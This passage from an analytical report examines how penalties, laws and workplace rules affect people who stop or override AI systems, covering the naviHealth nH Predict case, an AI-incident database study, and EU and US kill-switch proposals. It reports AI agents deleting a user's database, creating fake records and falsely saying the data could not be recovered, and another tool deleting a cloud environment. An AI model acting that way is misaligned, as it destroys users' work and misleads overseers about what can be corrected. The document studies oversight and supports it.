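The clearest reported case of an intervention penalty in live operation comes from American health insurance. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, manages care for patients who have left hospital but still need a nursing home or therapy. Its program, nH Predict, compares a patient with records of six million others and estimates how long the patient needs to stay. Case managers, most of them nurses or therapists, follow the patient's progress. A case manager who supports a longer stay than the program predicted is in effect overriding it.

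Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023) relays findings from STAT, a health news outlet that obtained internal documents about the targets these case managers had to meet. In 2022, managers told them to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 the company narrowed the target to 1%. Case managers who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, told STAT that the company fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on her paperwork. Her dismissal is weaker evidence than the documents because the company might have fired her for the paperwork alone.

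A case manager's discretion would depend on how the company calculated the target. If it applied to each patient, a 1% target would let her deviate from a 20-day prediction by only about five hours. If it applied to her average, she could offset a long stay with a short one. With 30 patients and an average prediction of 20 days, her predicted total would be 600 days, so a 3% target would allow 18 extra days and a 1% target only six. One patient who needed an extra week would exceed the 1% allowance. She would then have a reason to refuse the next patient more time, however strong that patient's case, much like the assistants that Tan and colleagues limited to a fixed number of interventions per game.

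In its training material, the company also suggested how case managers could respond to disagreement. If a nurse argued that it wasn't safe for a patient to leave, they could reply that the projection already adjusted for severity and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" Another former case manager told STAT that a supervisor had directed her to restart the review immediately for any patient who won an appeal. If that is true, a decision overturned on appeal might stay overturned for only a few days.

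In the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that followed, the families of two patients who had died alleged that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the algorithm, even when a patient needed more care. They cited STAT for the 1% target and the discipline, so the complaint is not independent evidence of either. They also alleged that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and called this the model's error rate. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

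UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict algorithm decides anyone's coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, may approve care but may not deny it. It says that only a physician can issue a denial, after an individual review based on Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict. Care coordinators use the program to plan for a patient's discharge and to help set review dates, but they ultimately decide the schedule using their own clinical judgement, according to the memorandum.

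Both accounts could be partly true. A physician sees a case only if a care coordinator refers it instead of approving the stay. If a target made coordinators less willing to approve long stays, they would refer more cases to physicians, which would probably lead to more denials even if no physician ever looked at the algorithm's prediction. The company has about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 physician reviewers, so the coordinators' habits could have a large effect.

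The plaintiffs asked for disciplinary records and performance targets, which could help settle whether the penalty existed and how it worked. The company objected that the coordinators' targets were irrelevant, because coordinators don't issue denials, and that searching the personnel files would be intrusive and burdensome. These objections are only about producing the records, so they neither confirm nor refute the allegation about discipline.

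The case may never resolve the question about deterrence. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge granted at least part of the plaintiffs' document requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Some of the documents go back to January 2017, according to a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose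 their experts. The parties were still preparing their evidence, and the court had not ruled on whether the allegations were true.

If STAT's account is right, this is a strong example of a penalty for overriding an AI system. The company set a target, tightened it and made employees' jobs depend on meeting it. Patients and their families bore nearly all the harm from a wrong prediction, so the case managers had little stake of their own. Under the threshold formula, that is when a penalty matters most. But the reports don't show how many case managers would have supported longer stays without the target. Researchers with access to the records might be able to find out by comparing how often similar patients stayed longer than predicted before and after the target changed from 3% to 1%, preferably alongside an insurer that had no such target.

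### Which step failed

Penalizing interventions can delay only the decision to step in, so an incident is evidence about penalties only if someone had noticed the problem and had a working way to stop it. At least one of those conditions was missing in the best-known incidents with AI agents.

Summer Yue decided quickly to stop OpenClaw from deleting her email, but her commands had no effect. Jason Lemkin, an investor using Replit's coding agent, learned about the damage to a database of business contacts too late to prevent it. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), a student essay based on press reports, relays Fortune's account of the incident. Lemkin had spent days building software on top of the database and had written the most important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and created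 4,000 fake user records. When he asked whether he could recover the data, the agent falsely told him that he couldn't. An operator who relied on that answer might have given up on a correction that was still possible, which is another reason to check the state of the system from a source that the agent doesn't control.

Lemkin had already begun to lose trust in the agent before the deletion, so he could perhaps have cut off its access to the database earlier. No rule discouraged him from doing so. But he had put eight days into the project, which could understandably lead someone to continue despite a vague doubt. Too few details have been published to tell whether that happened here.

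An incident at Amazon is more relevant to workplace pressure. According to Huang, the company set a target in 2025 for engineers to do at least 80% of each week's work with its AI coding tool. A few weeks later, the tool deleted a cloud environment to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. Such a target could discourage engineers from taking over, since work they do themselves might not count towards it. But nothing in Huang's account suggests that an engineer saw what the tool was about to do and held back because of the target. The outage may simply have resulted from giving the tool too much access.

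People also fail to use a stop button when it works, the danger is visible and nobody needs permission. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case that didn't involve AI. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, passengers walked past the marked stop button. A couple pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. The passengers may not have thought of the button, or each may have assumed that somebody else was dealing with it. A company could remove every penalty for stopping an AI agent and still have this problem if it hadn't told a specific person to use the stop control.

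### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, started with 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. Two language models from competing companies, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified each incident under rules he had written beforehand. He then settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure and decided the hardest cases himself.

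Perez found no stop of any kind in 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%). Either the system kept running or the harm was complete before anyone interrupted it. He asked whether each incident could have been stopped, and sorted the unstopped ones into two groups.

In 340 incidents, a stop was available, meaning that somebody could have pressed a switch or invoked a legal power, but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but lacked a necessary part. For 126 of these, the technology hadn't been built. For the other 506, the technology existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or make others use it. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics documented its errors for years, but neither the courts that heard challenges nor anyone else halted it. Perez classified no incident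 as impossible to stop.

So there were almost twice as many incidents in which nobody had a stop to use as incidents in which an available stop went unused. This suggests that hesitation is a smaller part of the overall problem than missing controls and missing authority. The table shows a different pattern for agents. The paper does not give the number of unused stops in each column, but Perez's other figures yield it by subtraction.

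| | Tools that only produce an output | Systems that assist a human decision | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Somebody stopped the system | 155 (18%) | 48 (23%) | 38 (32%) |
| A stop was available but unused | 190 (22%) | 103 (49%) | 47 (39%) |
| No usable stop | 538 (61%) | 59 (28%) | 35 (29%) |

Incidents with agents ended in a stop more often than incidents with other tools. When nobody stopped the agent, it was most often because people didn't use a stop that was available. In 30 of the 35 cases where agents had no usable stop, the missing part was technical.

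Some of the 47 unused stops may involve operators who hesitated, but Perez recorded no motives, so the number of such cases is unknown. The person who could have acted might have been a regulator, a cloud provider or a developer's chief executive, and might not have known about the problem. The agents in his data include cars and robots as well as software, and he warns that the models' judgements about autonomy were among the least reliable.

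His definition of a stop also includes interventions that came too late to prevent harm. He counts Uber's suspension of its test programme in 2018, after a test car had killed a pedestrian, because it interrupted the programme. Only 32 of the 241 stops in his data came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Most of the others were decisions by companies, agencies and courts, which usually take much longer to act than an operator at a screen.

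Conversely, he coded a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016 as having no usable stop because no technology at the time could have detected the truck and halted the car, even though the driver had a brake pedal. Because the coding is based on whether something could have halted the system, it can miss a chance for the human supervisor to intervene.

The classification is uncertain. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. He also checked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed five. His large category of missing legal authority depends on his convention of counting the spread of deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although he accepts that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance.

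The 80% figure also doesn't measure how often stops fail in live operation, because the database collects reports of harm and near harm, and an operator who stops an agent in time seldom makes the news. Suppose operators face 100 dangerous runs and stop 95 before anyone outside notices. The other five reach the database, and somebody interrupts one of them partway through. Then 80% of the cases in the database would have no stop, even though people had stopped 96 of the 100 runs.

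### How live operation differs from evaluation

Stopping an evaluation mainly destroys information, and engineers can often recover some of it by replaying the run. Stopping a live system destroys work or cuts off a service that people depend on. A single user of a coding agent may lose less than a minute's work, so a live stop can do much less damage than a stop in a long test, but it can do far more if the control is too broad. Perez describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't finish restoring access until 1 July.

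Stopping a system while it is running can cause a disaster. Perez recounts how firefighters in Quebec shut down a burning locomotive in July 2013, as the railway's instructions directed. The engine had been supplying air to the brakes of a parked oil train. The pressure slowly leaked away, the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Stopping an AI agent that does office work is unlikely to cause comparable harm, but stopping one that controls machinery might. An operator has good reason to hesitate before stopping such a machine unless engineers have worked out what will keep it safe afterward.

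A late stop in live operation also harms different people than one in a test. Evaluators design most tests so that failures harm only test equipment, although the test incidents of summer 2026 show that outsiders can still be at risk. In live operation, outsiders usually are at risk because the agent handles their money, records or care. The family of one patient in the UnitedHealth lawsuit paid about $150,000 for care after the insurer stopped covering it. The case manager was concerned for the patient but bore none of that loss, while under the reported penalty she could have lost her job for departing from the prediction.

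An evaluator can also isolate the system, but a live agent needs access to real accounts to be useful. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take about eight that nobody could undo. The estimate is rough, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could not separate real work from tests. For such actions, approval in advance is more useful than a fast stop button, and eight prompts in 1,000 actions should be few enough to avoid approval fatigue.

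Testing is the job of evaluation staff, but some tests in 2026 still ran with nobody watching closely. People who use an agent for real work usually do so because they have something else to do. Anthropic's data suggest that people supervise agents less as tasks get harder. Humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, since Claude sometimes labeled actions as involving a human when they did not. Someone who uses an agent for a long, complicated job may therefore need a separate monitor to alert them, because they are unlikely to be watching when the agent goes wrong.

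In both testing and live operation, supervisors can blame operators for intervening early. Tesla's test drivers said their supervisors told them they had taken over too soon, and naviHealth's case managers reportedly faced discipline for departing from the algorithm. Such blame is harder to justify in live operation, because waiting no longer produces a measurement that anyone needs. Customers and patients in live operation can complain if the operator waits too long, but their complaints may take years to have any effect, while a case manager would hear about a missed length-of-stay target much sooner. UnitedHealth ended one patient's coverage in July 2022, his family sued in November 2023, and the parties were still gathering evidence in September 2026.

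## What laws and workplace rules say about the right to stop a system

The EU AI Act and the leading American bill deal at length with whether a stop control must exist. They are vaguer about who may use it, and they hardly cover what an employer may do to someone who has used it. A right to stop an agent gives an operator little protection if her manager can dismiss her for using it.

### A stop button in European law

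The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or score people for credit. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. They must also be able to interrupt the system through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

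The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue about how far each one applies to its product. Article 14 also sets no time limit for reaching a safe state, so a system that takes ten minutes to reach one might comply even if the harm happens within nine seconds.

The Act makes it harder to accept an output than to reject it in one use, the remote identification of people by their face or another physical trait. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Most workplace rules instead require extra effort from the person who rejects an output.

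Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use of the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend that use and inform the provider and the authorities. An operator who stops a dangerous system may therefore be doing what the law requires of her employer, which would help her in a dispute.

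Suppose a European employer gave staff written authority to override a system and then disciplined them for using it, much as naviHealth reportedly disciplined case managers who missed its targets. A regulator could argue that the staff never had the authority Article 26 requires. The employer might reply that the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. If the regulator won, the employer could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but Article 26 wouldn't give dismissed staff their jobs back.

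None of this binds employers yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Even then, an agent that pays suppliers or cleans up a server will usually not count as high-risk.

### Authority that exists only on paper

The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 paper on human oversight rejects the assumption that operators have the authority to decide. Some managers in Poland's employment offices discouraged overrides, which a regulator could not have learned from the advisers' job descriptions alone.

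To find out whether operators have real authority to stop a system, a regulator would have to examine past overrides. It could check how often managers reversed them, whether operators needed anyone's agreement before an override took effect, and whether overrides appeared in operators' appraisals. A low number of overrides wouldn't show that operators lack authority, since they also rarely need to override a system that works well.

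### American proposals for a kill switch

In the United States, the closest equivalents are still proposals. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and only if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

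Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules and could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order on its own servers, not through a switch in a government building. The company would have to do so "as soon as practicable", and asking DHS to reconsider would not suspend the order. Defying an order could lead to a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

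The bill would also require DHS to consider measures short of a shutdown, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or going back to an earlier version. This is sensible because officials, like operators, will probably hesitate less if they can stop the part that worries them and leave the rest running.

The related Senate bill, Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would let companies decide when to use the switch. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, and the Senate did not vote on the bill itself. News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and that he proposed a committee to study the risks. Another House bill, the Frontier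 Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

California has moved further, but it has no shutdown power yet either. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September told state agencies to say by 16 November whether a kill switch was feasible. The order also asked for recommendations on having an independent organisation continually verify that the switch works, according to Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the idea revives part of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

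The resulting report proposes letting state officials order a halt. The order would take effect immediately, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate, identify lessons and update its guidance. Newsom has since had legislation drafted and wants lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

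| Proposal | Who could order a stop | When | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS | After a covered incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | If a system becomes uncontrollable | Fast-track attempt blocked in the Senate |
| Frontier Act | The commerce secretary | If the company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in the House, with changes under discussion |
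| California's recommendations | State officials | If catastrophe or loss of control threatens | Legislation drafted but not passed |

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the current term ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He will join the House Democratic leadership that month, so the bill may have a better chance in the next Congress if it fails in this one.

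### How far the proposals reach an operator

These proposals mostly concern a company's power over its models, or a government's power over the company. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the more practical question of who gets to stop a vendor's model running inside a customer's software, the vendor or the customer's head of IT. The vendor could cut off every customer, the head of IT could revoke one agent's access, and the clerk who watches the payments could stop one run. The clerk will usually notice a problem first, but the House bill gives her no role.

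The bill could still affect her indirectly, through what the company has to report. Companies would have to tell DHS about a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Stopping a model is not in itself a covered incident. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage is one, so an operator who prevents that harm by stopping the system early can spare the company a report. A loss of control also counts, even if it does no damage, and the company would have to report it whether she stopped the system early or waited.

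The weak point is the word "aware". A stop creates a record that something looked wrong, and a manager who dreads reporting might prefer that nobody look closely. California's recommendations would add to this pressure by cutting the state's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The faster deadline is probably worth having, since outsiders may need to protect themselves quickly. But companies would have to make sure the operator who stopped the system doesn't bear the burden of the hurried report.

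The House bill mostly excludes evaluations, because a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company are no longer in a controlled environment. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exclusion still applied. The exclusion therefore leaves a gap during testing, when staff already have a reason to let a run continue.

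### Protection for the person who presses stop

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not protect an employee who stops a system in good faith, and neither does the House bill. The House bill mentions good faith only as a reason to reduce a company's penalty. It also counts "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" as a covered incident, but does not specify who must do the interfering. A manager who reversed an operator's decision to stop a system might fit that wording, though the sponsors probably had the AI system in mind.

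Whistleblower laws come closer to protecting people who stop a system, but they protect people for reporting a danger. The EU's whistleblower rules protect anyone who reports a breach of the EU AI Act. California already protects some AI whistleblowers, and the new recommendations would add contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. In Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in committee since May 2025. Such a law might protect the clerk if she let the fraudulent payments go through and then told a regulator, but probably not if she stopped the payments and turned out to be wrong about the fraud.

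General workplace safety law protects workers who act on their own against serious danger, and the AI texts have no similar clause. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, a worker who faces serious and imminent danger, to herself or others, and cannot reach her immediate superior must be able to take appropriate steps. Her employer may not put her at a disadvantage for doing so unless she was careless or negligent. The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 similarly protects a worker who takes appropriate steps against a danger she reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. The British test suits an operator better because it protects her even if she was wrong about the danger, as long as her belief was reasonable at the time.

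These laws could protect a safety driver who brakes for a cyclist or a technician who halts a factory robot. They are much less likely to help when the threat is to money or data. The European clause would also be hard to apply to an operator who could have phoned her manager but had only a few seconds to act.

Company policy could fill the gap, but employers seldom publish their disciplinary rules, so it is hard to know how many already protect staff who stop a system. Among laboratory safety frameworks, the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised to protect staff from retaliation for reporting possible breaches of the policy, but this again covers reporting rather than stopping a system. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause activity when a severe alert remains unresolved after 30 minutes may do more for an operator in practice. A manager would find it harder to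 blame someone who paused a run under that rule, because she was following an instruction, but the rule would not protect her in this way if she acted on her own suspicion after five minutes.

### Blame for stopping and blame for waiting

An operator can also be blamed for failing to intervene. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

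In the Uber crash in Arizona, the software had misclassified the pedestrian, but prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some blame because she had been looking down, but the courts never had to weigh her share of the failure against the company's.

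Blaming operators for failing to intervene can offset a penalty for intervening, but only if they could have noticed the danger. Punishing them for failures they had no chance to catch gives them a reason to avoid the job.

The law can also punish an operator for overriding a system. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one. Giving the standard dose protected the doctor from blame only when the AI had recommended it. Participants judged a doctor who overrode the AI to give the standard dose no more favorably than one who followed its unusual advice. They were responding to a written scenario, and a real jury would hear expert evidence, but the results suggest that professionals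 who override an AI system can lose the usual protection of having followed standard practice.

If an operator gets 1 point of blame for a wrong stop and 20 for letting harm happen, she should stop the agent once the probability of harm passes about 5%. Doubling both kinds of blame leaves this threshold unchanged, as with accountability for accuracy.

An operator can also ask her manager to decide. Suppose that asking causes her 0.2 points of embarrassment and moves all the blame to the manager. She will ask whenever the probability of harm is between 1% and 80%. If both kinds of blame double, that range widens to between 0.5% and 90%. If she had to decide alone, she would stop the agent at 5%, but now she could think harm is 50% likely and still be waiting for a reply, as the employee at Notre-Dame was when his manager didn't answer the phone. Heavy blame of both kinds can therefore cause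 delay even when the two risks are perfectly balanced. A company could avoid most of this delay by telling operators to pause the agent first and ask afterwards.

### The case for making overrides costly

There are good reasons to make people think before they override a system. If ten officers decide similar benefit claims and each departs from the program's recommendation on instinct, two claimants with the same circumstances may get different results. Some departures will also reflect prejudice. A duty to give reasons discourages such departures and gives claimants something to challenge on appeal. The study of bail decisions supports this argument, since most judges' overrides had a poor record.

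Placing the same burden on every override discourages good overrides as well as bad ones, as the extra typing did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Whether an office benefits from the burden depends on how serious wrong overrides are compared with missed ones.

Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Officers correct 40 of the errors but also overturn 60 correct decisions. A new form halves both the corrections and the mistaken overrides.

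| | Without the form | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions that nobody corrected | 10 | 30 |
| Right decisions that officers spoiled | 60 | 30 |
| Total errors | 70 | 60 |
| Total harm, if a missed error is 5 times as bad | 110 | 180 |

The form helps if a missed error and a spoiled decision are about equally bad, but it does harm once a missed error is more than one and a half times as bad. The two may be about equally bad for benefit claims that could go either way, particularly if claimants can appeal. The case for the form is weak for an agent that may be deleting records or paying a thief, because a missed error is then usually far worse than a short pause.

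The consistency argument also applies better to overriding a decision than to stopping a system. An officer who overrides a benefit decision replaces it with her own judgement, and the claimant lives with the result, while an operator who pauses an agent decides very little, because she or someone else can restart it. Article 14 lists overriding an output and interrupting a system as separate abilities, and a company could likewise require reasons for a final decision about a person but not for a pause.

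### Recording a stop without penalising it

Companies can keep an audit trail without penalizing operators for stopping a system. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Software can record the time of a stop, the agent's last actions and what was on the operator's screen without asking her for anything. If engineers need her reasons, they can ask her later in the shift, when the agent no longer needs her attention.

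Recording a stop can penalize the operator. She may have to fill in a form before the stop takes effect, or her bonus may depend on the number of stops. A log that contains only interventions can also penalize her, because it opens her decision to scrutiny but omits operators who did not act on a warning. A fairer log would include the warnings that nobody acted on.

A rule protecting operators who stop a system should still let employers discipline someone who does it to sabotage a rival's project or get out of work. The employer should have to show bad faith with evidence beyond the fact that the stop was unneeded. An operator who stops the system too often in good faith probably needs training or a better display. If her colleagues do all the restarting, the company could also give her a share of that work.

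Legislators could fairly easily write a rule that forbids employers to use a bare count of stops in pay, promotion or discipline, and lets an operator challenge a dismissal that followed a stop made in good faith. The rule would be harder to enforce where the pressure is informal, because a supervisor's remark like those Tesla's test drivers described leaves no entry in a log. Airlines' experience with no-fault policies is also a reason not to expect too much from a promise of protection alone.
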